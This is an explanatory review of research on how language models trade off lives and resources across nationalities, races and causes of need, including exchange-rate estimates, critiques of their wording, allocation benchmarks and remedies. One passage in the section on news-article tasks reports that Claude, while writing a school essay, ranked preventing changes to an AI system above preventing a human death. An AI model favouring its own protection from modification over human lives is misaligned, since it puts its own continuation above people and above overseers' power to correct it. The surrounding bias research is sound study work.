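Two groups of people count equally when their curves give the same utility. If two countries share the slope a and have the constants b₁ and b₂, one life in the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. The casualty ratio has the same form, so a shallow slope inflates an exchange rate in the same way. (If the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many people are involved, and the method combines conversions in both directions.)

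Suppose, using invented numbers, that the curve is 0.5·ln(N) + 0.5 for Nigerians and 0.5·ln(N) − 1 for Americans. The constants differ by 1.5, so one Nigerian life would be worth exp(1.5/0.5), or about 20, American lives. If the slope were 1 instead of 0.5, the same gap would make one Nigerian life worth only about 4.5 American lives.

A rate of 20 also doesn't mean that the model always chooses one Nigerian over fewer than 20 Americans. If σ is 0.5 for both outcomes, the model in this example chooses one Nigerian over ten Americans about 69 percent of the time.

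### GPT-4o's order

GPT-4o gave the most weight to lives in Nigeria, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It weighted one Japanese life about the same as ten American lives, and one Nigerian life about the same as 20 American lives.

The attention hypothesis predicts nearly the reverse. English-language news covers American deaths heavily, and it covers deaths in rich countries more than deaths in poor ones. Nobody has measured attention per death in GPT-4o's training text, but evidence on how often models mention different countries is consistent with this pattern. Schwöbel and colleagues tested ten base models, and all ten mentioned the same five countries far too rarely for their number of English speakers. Those five include Nigeria and Pakistan, the top two countries in GPT-4o's order.

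If American deaths get ten times as much attention each as Nigerian deaths (an invented figure), then on the strict reading one American life should count as ten Nigerian lives, which means a slope b of one in the equation for the experiment with invented countries. GPT-4o's choices instead imply that one Nigerian life counts as 20 American lives. With a at zero, this gives b = ln(1/20)/ln(10), or about −1.3, which contradicts both the strict reading and the looser one, which requires b to be positive.

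This is good evidence that attention per death isn't the main influence on how a finished assistant weighs lives in different countries, but it may still have some influence. Heavy coverage could raise the weight of American lives somewhat while something stronger lowers it, and an exchange rate reflects only the net result.

### Newer models

In October 2025, another writer applied a similar method to newer models, comparing people by race, sex, immigration status and religion. As with countries, the models often gave low weights to groups that people tend to regard as privileged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving white people about an eighth as much as saving Black people and an eighteenth as much as saving South Asians. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally, but valued white people only about a twentieth as much as the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave results much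 like GPT-5's.

The exception was Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which gave roughly equal weight to people of every race and sex tested. The writer believed that xAI had done this deliberately and urged the company to publish its method. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a capable model needn't value the lives of some groups much more than others.

Some of the other rates are hard to read as the values a model places on people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration category and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two terms largely describe the same people. The model seems to have responded to the words and the kind of writing they appear in.

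*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) revisited this question by fitting utilities for seven models to their pairwise choices about saving people of different nationalities. The utilities predicted between 89 and 95 percent of the country choices held back for testing. For every model, the three highest-ranked outcomes each saved 60 people and the three lowest-ranked each saved one, so the number of lives mattered. The table gives the countries in those outcomes.

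| Model | Three highest-ranked (60 people saved) | Three lowest-ranked (1 person saved) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Kenya, Ethiopia, DR Congo | Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan |
| Kimi K2.5 | Eswatini, DR Congo, Tanzania | North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Russia |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Indonesia, Bangladesh, Vietnam | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Turkmenistan |
| GLM-5.1 | Nigeria, Sudan, Ethiopia | Norway, Saudi Arabia, Germany |
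| MiMo V2.5 Pro | DR Congo, Sudan, Yemen | Russia, Germany, United States |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Bangladesh, Yemen, Sudan | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Maldives |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | DR Congo, Ethiopia, Yemen | Finland, Norway, United Kingdom |

These are rankings, so they don't give an exchange rate, and the differences between neighbouring countries are often tiny. But the broad pattern is the same as GPT-4o's. All the countries in the middle column are poor or middle-income, and most are in Africa. Russia is in the bottom three for five of the seven models, although Cai and colleagues estimated that a disaster there gets the same American coverage as one in Nigeria with ten times as many deaths.

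However, less media attention does not always go with a higher ranking. Some models ranked Turkmenistan and the Maldives near the bottom, although both countries seldom make international news.

### Why poorer countries might come first

GPT-4o may value lives in poorer countries more because it has learned that patients there are less likely to get treatment, so outside help makes more difference. Its ranking of countries runs almost exactly from the lowest national income per person to the highest. Mazeika has said that the team checked for this by specifying that the people "would otherwise die", and that the exchange rates hardly changed. If so, unequal access to treatment doesn't explain the ranking, because nobody in either group would survive without help.

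The model might still give priority to people whose lives are harder, as some moral philosophers do. Nigerians are also much younger on average than Americans, so saving a Nigerian may add more years of life than saving an American, though far fewer than 20 times as many.

Need explains the newer rankings less well. Kimi K2.5 ranked North Korea last even though the country is very poor, and Saudi Arabia and Russia often ranked below richer countries. All three, like Turkmenistan, have authoritarian governments. The rankings may conflate views of a government with the value of its citizens' lives, which would be a different moral mistake from valuing lives by their news coverage.

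The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (2026) asks models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which of two countries they trust more to be a force for good, and whose growing influence they would welcome more. Neither question is about saving lives, so the answers don't measure how much models value lives in each country. But researchers could test whether models place less value on the lives of people from countries they trust less.

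Post-training is another possible explanation. Developers train assistants not to demean poor or marginalised groups, and a model could learn from this to favour those groups whenever it has to choose. Grok 4 Fast's near-equal weights fit this account, since the model was presumably trained on much of the same public text as other models. Further training can change such choices. *Utility Engineering* describes training a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73 to 91 percent on questions held back for testing.

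The same paper emphasizes pretraining more. More capable models have more similar utilities, and the paper suggests that this is because they are trained on overlapping text. Post-training could also explain the similarity, since developers pursue similar goals and sometimes train on the answers of other companies' models. Chinese companies made six of the seven models in the table above. Their rankings are so similar to those of the American models that the opinions of American raters are unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the Chinese models picked up those opinions by training on American models' answers.

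Low coverage could also lead to higher value weights, because it prompts people to write that the victims deserve more attention. Brazilek and Dunn concluded from their experiments on animal welfare that a model learns a position more from text that asserts it than from text that only describes a scene. Reporters covering a fatal crash in Ohio rarely argue that the victims' lives matter, but charities, UN agencies and columnists writing about Sudan, Yemen or the Democratic Republic of Congo often do, because they are trying to get readers to care about an overlooked crisis.

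This account fits the results well, particularly the high ranks of Sudan, Yemen and DR Congo. But it is only a conjecture, because nobody seems to have measured what share of the text about each country makes moral claims about its people. The account also does little to explain why GPT-5.4 mini ranked Indonesia and Vietnam so high.

### Whether the question is about saving lives

All of these explanations assume that the exchange rates measure how much the model values people. A critic who reran the released code doubted this. The original question asks which state of the world the model would prefer, but leaves out what happens to the people in the other option. If option A saved 600 people in one group, the critic added that 500 people in the other group died, and did the reverse for option B.

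| Wording | Nigeria | Japan | United States | US lives per Japanese life | US lives per Nigerian life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.87 | 1 | 0.16 | 6.2 | 12 |
| Deaths made explicit | 1.21 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 2 |

The country columns give GPT-4o's weight for a life in each country relative to one in Japan. The last column is the ratio of those weights, which falls from about 12 (1.87/0.16) to about 2 (1.21/0.60). The countries stayed in the same order, but most of the gap between them disappeared. The gap between religions also shrank, from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The critic wasn't sure that such a noisy method could distinguish a rate this small from equality.

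Using the original wording, the critic found a rate of 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, well below the published rate of about ten. An exchange rate can therefore change considerably when the same question is repeated.

According to the critic, GPT-4o was judging which of two pieces of news would be more welcome, not deciding whom to save. News that someone has recovered from malaria in Nigeria is plainly good, because malaria is common there. The same news from the United States is more worrying, because it suggests that malaria may be spreading in a country that rarely has it. Someone who values both patients equally could reasonably prefer the news from Nigeria. Converting that preference into an exchange rate would make it look as if they valued Nigerian lives more.

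Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to compare pieces of news, through the states of the world that each one implies, but agreed that the team should have been clearer about whether choosing one outcome ruled out the other. Mazeika also argued that the malaria example doesn't apply, because people die of terminal illness in every country, so news that an American patient recovered implies little else about the United States.

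That seems mostly right, and it makes the news reading a doubtful explanation for a gap as large as twelvefold. But it doesn't explain why the gap shrank to twofold. If the original question had already measured how GPT-4o trades one group's lives against another's, spelling out the trade should have made little difference. Perhaps the word "die" made the question look like a moral dilemma, and GPT-4o then applied a rule about equal treatment that it had learned in post-training. In that case, neither number is the model's single true exchange rate.

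The rate of two is the better estimate of a value weight, because the reworded question makes it clear that saving one group means losing the other. It still implies a higher weight for the lives that get less attention, which is the opposite of what the attention hypothesis predicts. With the invented tenfold gap in attention, b would be about −0.3 instead of −1.3.

In their own robustness checks, Mazeika and colleagues had translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, relabelled the options and rephrased the request. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated, which is good evidence that the ranking of outcomes is stable. It is much weaker evidence that the exchange rates are stable, because utilities can stay highly correlated while the gaps between countries shrink. The critic's rewording left Nigeria, Japan and the United States in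 the same order but cut the exchange rate between Nigeria and the United States by five-sixths.

In the same exchange, Mazeika reported that the rates move "much closer to 1" when models reason before answering, and compared answers given without and with reasoning to people's quick and considered judgments. This could matter a lot in practice because most leading models can now reason before they answer, although developers may skip reasoning to save time or money. Zhou and Ackerman turned reasoning off when they measured utilities, so their rankings also reflect quick answers.

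### An option for "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, changed the allowed answers instead of the outcomes. They took the 11 countries in GPT-4o's ranking and asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between every pair, in both directions and three times. One version used a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one country. The other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

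GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" in all 330 trials (55 pairs, each tested three times in both directions). Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent hierarchy came from the forced choice, not from a stable preference inside the model.

GPT-4o may also have answered neutrally because it has learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer. A person with a mild bias might tick "no preference" on a questionnaire and still lean one way when made to choose. An assistant trained to treat people equally would be even more likely to do this. The neutral answers are therefore strong evidence of GPT-4o's stated preferences but weaker evidence of how it would choose if it had to.

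Forced choices have the opposite weakness, since a model may break a tie using some trivial feature of the outcomes. But if GPT-4o compared the number of lives first and used nationality only to break ties, the exchange rates would be close to one. A rate of 12 requires it to choose the smaller group quite often. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't show how often GPT-4o would still choose the smaller group if it could decline to choose.

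In the same paper, they found that five leading models often changed their answers to opinion surveys when the options ran from worst to best instead of from best to worst. The changes were frequently larger than the typical difference between the answers of people in different countries. A value weight that only one wording has produced therefore deserves little confidence.

### The same choice inside a news article

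People rarely ask an assistant to compare two states of the world, and are more likely to ask it to write something in which one life or another gets priority. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the task affects models' choices. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, a Qwen model and two Llama models) made more than 1.2 million choices, some with no task and others while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

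One part of the study covered 50 outcomes, including preventing one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions. The other outcomes involved money, animals, world events and the power or survival of AI systems. The broad ranking hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but exchange rates between outcomes changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

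The shift of 2.47 can't be applied directly to the figure of 20 Americans per Nigerian, because the two exchange rates are calculated differently. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero, then divide one outcome's utility by another's. *Utility Engineering* instead calculates how many people must be saved for two utilities to match. If one outcome has a utility of 2 and another has a utility of 1, the first method gives a rate of 2, while the second can give almost any rate, depending on the slope of the log curve.

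Dividing by a utility close to zero also produces very large ratios, which may be why the most extreme 5 percent of pairs shifted at least 38-fold on average. A typical shift between two settings was about 1.55-fold. The highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if the task has no effect. Still, Trhlik and colleagues have good evidence that noise isn't the only cause, because about 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

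The table compares choices made during each task with choices made without a task, for the outcomes about human lives. The average movement is the average number of places an outcome moved on the list of 50 outcomes.

| Task | Average movement | Share of changes that were significant |
|---|---|---|
| News article | 3.0 places | 24% |
| Reddit post | 3.9 places | 37% |
| School essay | 3.7 places | 49% |
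| Video blog script | 3.0 places | 21% |

If a model learned news values by learning to write news, asking it for a news article might bring them out. The news task changed the ranking of lives, but no more than the video blog did and less than the Reddit post or the school essay. These figures count moves up and down the ranking alike, so they don't show whether the lives that get the most coverage moved up. Checking that would be easy and would test the attention hypothesis more directly than the neutral question does.

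Lives can also move on the full list because their ranking against money or animals changes. About 38 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's comparisons for human lives changed significantly, the highest share of any model. But when Trhlik and colleagues compared only the outcomes about lives with each other, the correlation between any two of Claude's rankings was at least 0.96. The task mostly affected how Claude ranked lives against other things. For instance, when writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing a death in six of the seven regions, but when writing a news article, it ranked preventing a death in any region higher.

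The other models ranked lives less consistently. The lowest correlation was 0.59 for the larger Llama model and 0.42 for Qwen. For those models, which region's people get priority can depend on what the user asks for.

### Where ChatGPT does favour rich countries

When asked to compare places, models have shown a pattern that does resemble media attention. *The Silicon Gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between places in 20.3 million pairwise questions, many of which had no correct answer. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the paper found that the model consistently favoured rich, white and Western places, and it treats this as a built-in feature of generative AI. The larger GPT-4o gave nearly the same answers.

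GPT-4o seems to favour rich countries when asked which places have attractive qualities, and poor countries when asked whose lives to save. These answers are compatible, since someone can think that Paris is more glamorous than Lagos without thinking that Parisians' lives matter more. There is more text about rich countries, including more travel writing, film and advertising, which could easily affect a model's impression of a place. The contrast is a reason not to treat every geographical bias as evidence that a model values lives unequally.

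The larger amount of text could also lead models to choose a country because it is familiar, just as Chan and colleagues' models tended to pick common names early in training. Also asking which country has *worse* vibes would help test this.

Trhlik and colleagues retested the finding with 15 countries, seven in the Global North (roughly, rich countries) and eight in the Global South. They had five models compare the countries on two factual questions, about democracy and life expectancy, and on four matters of taste: which had better vibes, cooler people, more beautiful people and a more interesting culture.

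On the matters of taste, Claude, Mistral and Qwen, which come from the United States, France and China, favoured the Global South. The bias towards rich countries is therefore not universal, and it doesn't depend simply on where the developer is based. The retest didn't include GPT-4o-mini, so the original result may well be correct for that model.

The task also affected which countries the models favoured. Each model leaned further towards the Global North than its own average across the five settings when it had no task, and further towards the South when writing a video blog. On matters of taste, the gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries moved by 1.9 places out of 15 between tasks, compared with 0.4 places on factual questions. Rewording the instructions had much less effect. An audit that only asks questions without a task will therefore tend to overstate a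 model's preference for rich countries.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

No published study appears to compare exchange rates for lives with measurements of attention per death. The claim that GPT-4o's order is nearly the reverse of the attention order is based on general findings about coverage, and it is most reliable for the countries at the top and bottom of the ranking. For countries in the middle, such as Brazil and Japan, we don't know which country's deaths get more attention in the training text. Nobody seems to have published exchange rates by country for the strongest models of late 2026 either. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because of the cost, and the Center for AI Safety dashboard covers newer models, but its questions are about trust and influence.

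No one seems to have compared the exchange rates of base models with those of their post-trained versions, either. *Utility Engineering* tested only chat models, as did the later studies. This gap is more serious for the attention hypothesis, because pretraining could teach a model to put more value on lives in countries whose deaths get more coverage, and post-training could then reverse that pattern and produce the results we see now.

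Researchers could start with OLMo 2, one of the models in *Utility Engineering*, because its base model and training text are public, as well as the assistant. They could measure each country's attention per death in the training text, and the model's exchange rates before and after post-training. If the base model also valued lives in poor countries most, that preference would probably come from the text, perhaps from moral writing about neglected victims. If the base model favoured the countries with the most coverage, post-training would be the likely cause of the reversal.

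A base model's choice depends on the text it is continuing, so the researchers would have to ask the question in many kinds of document and report the range of exchange rates along with the average.

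## Whether stated equality carries over into decisions

When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option of having no preference between countries, it chose that option every time. But people who use a model to divide a budget or rank patients don't usually ask it whether everyone counts equally. Its stated belief in equality helps the people affected only if it influences how the model divides the budget or ranks the patients.

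### Associations, self-description and choices

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested the altruism of 24 models in three ways. Each model sorted 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", into "self-interest" and "other-interest". It then advised a friend on 17 either/or choices, such as whether to relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move. Finally, it rated its own altruism from 1 to 7 on 15 items.

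The models averaged 0.87 on the word test, where 1 means that a model put every kind word under "other-interest" and every unkind one under "self-interest". They chose the unselfish option 65.6 percent of the time, while their self-ratings came to 77.5 percent of the maximum. Word-test scores did not significantly predict choices (r = .22, p = .29). Grok 4 Fast and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same word score, but Grok chose the unselfish option 56 percent of the time and Claude 85 percent.

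Inferring value weights from associations is risky. Suppose a model links one country's name with holidays and another's with famine. It could easily have learned this from news coverage, but we can't infer from the link whose lives the model would save.

The evidence is limited, though. With only 24 models, the true correlation could be anything from slightly negative to about .57. Sorting "generous" under "other-interest" also requires little more than knowing what the words mean, and ten of the models scored above 0.9, so there was little variation in scores to correlate with other measures. Andric compared models with one another, so a single model's associations with different countries could still predict how that model treats those countries.

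The 12-point gap between self-ratings and choices is harder to interpret, because a self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 isn't a prediction of unselfish choices 77.5 percent of the time. Some "selfish" choices are also good advice, such as waiting for help instead of swimming out to a drowning stranger.

### Dividing money among people in need

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested a task much closer to real allocation. Lukk wrote requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, based on common themes in 1.3 million campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. The applicants' names signalled their race and gender. Each request had five versions. One gave no cause for the need, and the other four covered three causes. In one set, the applicant is behind on rent after losing the use of a car. The four versions that give a cause cite an accident, an engine fault the applicant had ignored, drunk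 driving, and drunk driving by an applicant who has since started counselling.

Fourteen models rated requests one at a time, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among them. In "transparent" prompts, the requests differed in only one respect, such as the applicants' names. In "disguised" prompts, the stories in the requests also differed, which made the comparison less obvious.

When only the names differed, the median model split the money equally every time. Some models broke the rules of the ranking task by giving everyone the same rank. In disguised prompts, the median model split the money equally in only 2 percent of the race comparisons and 28 percent of the gender comparisons.

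The table shows the average gaps in dollars. The last column divides each gap by an equal share of the money, which depends on how many applicants were in the prompt.

| Comparison | Average gap | Gap relative to an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Race, transparent | $36 | 1% |
| Race, disguised | $121 | 5% |
| Gender, transparent | $25 | 0.5% |
| Gender, disguised | $102 | 2% |
| Outside cause over own choice | $469 | 23% |
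| Own choice over stigmatised cause | $691 | 35% |
| Stigmatised cause, with over without efforts to change | $795 | 40% |

An equal split is the right answer when only the names differ, so it isn't evidence of hypocrisy. The disguised prompts are a better test of whether equality carries over, and they produced gaps three to four times as large. Part of that increase may be noise. The race and gender figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation raises them, and there is probably more random variation when the stories differ. Because the figures leave out direction, they also don't show which group got less.

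The other two tasks do show differences by race. The models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants over white ones when rating applicants individually, but put Asian applicants slightly behind white ones when ranking them.

The models openly gave far more weight to the cause of need than to race or gender. Even when requests differed only in cause, the median model split the money equally just 3 percent of the time. Lukk notes that people judge claims for help in a similar way. A model could therefore treat every nationality alike and still give less to flood victims who had ignored an evacuation order. That gap would come from a judgment about blame, with no obvious connection to how many articles covered the flood.

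### Requests from richer and poorer countries

AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor who can send a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV to only one of two people, one from the Global North and one from the Global South. In the human experiment that inspired the study, people with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive paywalled articles than people with German names.

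The large models instead favored the southern requester. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that person 87 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81 percent and GPT-4o 75 percent. They seem to have responded mainly to national income. All three nearly always chose people from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda, while GPT-4o chose people from rich Gulf states such as Qatar in less than a third of comparisons. When the two countries had equal incomes, the preference for the South was weak or absent.

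Two small models favoured the North. Llama 3.1 8B chose the southern requester 30 percent of the time and Gemma 3n 15 percent. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that this may reflect weaker post-training or the geographic skew of the training text. If the training text is responsible, something like the attention hypothesis might hold for models with less post-training. But the small models differ from the large ones in many ways, and their choices may instead reflect a prediction that a Dutch researcher would make better use of a dataset.

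None of these preferences appeared when the models considered one request at a time, because they approved every request. An audit that tested only single requests would have found perfect equality. Claude declined to make the forced choice in 3.3 percent of prompts, typically saying that choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination.

Models' immigration decisions also seem to depend on the format of the task. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), nationality mostly had no significant effect when models chose between applicants, but GPT models favoured people from Germany and France over people from Poland when evaluating applicants by origin.

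### The price of an hour

Models put a higher price on the time of people in richer countries. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept sums from $1 to $25 for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. It varied only the user's country, across 193 countries, and estimated the sum at which each model switched from "no" to "yes".

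The average was $12.20 for Europe and $7.50 for Africa. Every model gave Europe the highest figure, and all but one gave Africa the lowest. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged $6.60 for Europe and $2.30 for Africa.

This order is roughly the reverse of how models rank lives, and it resembles the order of media attention much more closely. Someone who studied only the price of time might conclude that models had learned from the news to value Europeans more.

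Wages are a better explanation. An hour's delay costs more in lost earnings where pay is higher, and economists often value time this way. Average income explained more than 80 percent of the variation between countries for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2. African countries also weren't unusually low for their economic output. About half of them were above a line fitted to output per person, compared with about a quarter of countries in Asia and South America.

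A smaller payment can also be worth more to the person who gets it. If a European earned $50 a day and an African earned $5 (both numbers are invented), DeepSeek's averages would give the European 13 percent of a day's pay and the African 46 percent.

That doesn't make the lower price fair. If an airline delays both people on the same flight and their assistants negotiate compensation, the African passenger settles for about a third as much. The airline saves money because one passenger is poor, even if the assistants value both passengers equally.

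The wage explanation also works less well for the other three models. Income explained only about a quarter of the variation for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. Under one wording, Mistral's price was $25 in all 193 countries, so its regional gaps disappeared. A direct test would be to include each user's wage in the prompt. If two users with the same wage still got different prices, wages couldn't explain the difference.

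### Named victims and large numbers

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one identified person than to a large group. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested 16 models for it. Each model read about either a named child or food shortages affecting millions, then decided how much of $5 to donate.

The models gave $4.06 on average for the child and $3.79 for the millions. The gap is 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the estimate from a review of human studies, though a large 2023 replication found no effect in people. Kimi K2.5 gave more for the child ($4.36 versus $3.18), but GPT-5.2 gave more for the millions ($3.95 versus $3.27).

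Raiyan argues that post-training amplifies the effect, because the effect was 1.38 standard deviations in the assistant version of Llama 3 70B and 0.47 in the base model. In dollars, however, the gaps were nearly the same, at 99 cents for the assistant and 86 cents for the base model. Most of the difference in standard deviations seems to arise because the assistant's answers varied less.

The models didn't give more when there were more victims. They gave $3.29 for one victim and $2.38 for three million. With full personal stories, they gave a group of eight the same amount as one person. This doesn't show that a model would save one life over eight, since $5 buys the same amount of food however many people are hungry. Models clearly take numbers into account when the choice is about saving lives, as they did in Zhou and Ackerman's rankings.

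Another experiment varied where the victims lived. Named victims in places such as the United States received $4.08, and those in places such as sub-Saharan Africa received $3.80. The attention hypothesis predicts a gap in this direction, but the gap came largely from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 and $2.76 respectively.

In nearly all of these experiments, the prompt told the model to answer "as a person would". One of the named children, Rokia from Mali, also comes from a famous 2007 experiment on this effect, and the models could almost always define the effect when asked. Some models may therefore have been imitating the participants in that research.

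If the effect is real, news coverage could influence a model's decisions even if it hadn't changed the model's values during training. If an aid agency's prompt included press reports that told individual stories about one group and gave only totals for the other, Kimi K2.5 might favour the first group because of those reports alone.

### Patients with different backgrounds

Language models' medical decisions can also change with details that have little to do with medicine. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), a study of emergency triage, found that many prominent models favoured some demographic groups over others.

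In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models how strongly they recommended each of two patients for a treatment. Either patient would gain about 20 years of healthy life if the treatment worked, but it was slightly more likely to work for Person A. The models then answered again with one sentence about the patients' backgrounds added to the prompt. Descriptions of wealth, race and caring duties changed the recommendations most.

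Letting the model see its first answer made a significant difference to the size of the shift in 16 of the 32 combinations of four models and eight kinds of background. In 11 of them, it moved the recommendation further towards Person B, the patient with the lower chance of success. A hospital that tested a model with separate questions could therefore misjudge how it behaves in a longer conversation.

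Nationality wasn't one of the eight kinds of background. The most direct test of whether news coverage affects models' decisions would be to have them divide relief among the victims of disasters that received different amounts of coverage per death. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### Remedies

In some prompts, Lukk told models to favour either those "who would benefit most" or those "most deserving of support". Both instructions widened the gaps between causes of need rather than narrowing them. In disguised prompts, the median gap between outside causes and the applicant's own choices rose from $165 to $280 when the prompt named benefit, and to $381 when it named merit. The bonus for efforts to change rose from $100 to $433 and $467, respectively.

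A wider gap makes sense for merit but less for benefit, since a person who ignored an engine fault needs the rent money as much as one who had an accident. An agency that wants models to disregard blame would probably have to tell them to, and then check that they do.

Raiyan tested instructions about how to reason before donating.

| Instruction | Gift for a named child | Gift for millions | Gap |
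|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 |

When models thought about lives saved per dollar, they no longer favored the named child, mostly because they gave more to the millions. General step-by-step thinking more than doubled the gap. This is surprising because Mazeika reports that exchange rates between lives move closer to one when models reason first. The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons at all.

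Explaining the identifiable victim effect to the models strengthened it. Gifts for the named child stayed the same, but gifts for the millions fell by 18 cents. Raiyan also reports that presenting both causes together halves the effect, but that figure doesn't compare the two causes directly. When the models had to split $5 between them, they gave the child $2.47 and the general fund $1.28, a much wider gap than when each cause appeared alone.

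Giving models numbers has had mixed results. GPT-4o's exchange rates between countries moved much closer to equality when the question stated the deaths on both sides. But in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, adding event counts lowered both models' scores in the least-covered countries. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving a model accurate death tolls makes it divide relief more fairly.

A simpler fix is to ask each question with the options in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, which largely cancels the effect of order. In AlDahoul and colleagues' test with paywalled articles, Llama chose the southern requester at most 14 percent of the time when that person came second and at least 71 percent of the time when they came first, though it still favoured the North overall.

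Training can change preferences more deeply, but the change may not affect every kind of answer. After being trained to match a simulated citizens' assembly, the small Llama model agreed with the assembly much more often on either/or choices. But on open-ended questions, it gave the answer its own preferences ranked highest only 30 percent of the time, slightly less often than before training.

In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes a small, readable model that would learn how to allocate aid from the judgments of people in many cultures. It would rank households for a person to review and could not reject anyone. Nowak proposes it partly because automated targeting already makes serious mistakes. A programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest households missed 53 percent of those it was meant to reach in a rural evaluation. AllotNet passed all sixteen planned checks on an invented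 population whose preferences Nowak had set in advance, but it has not yet been trained on real people's judgments.
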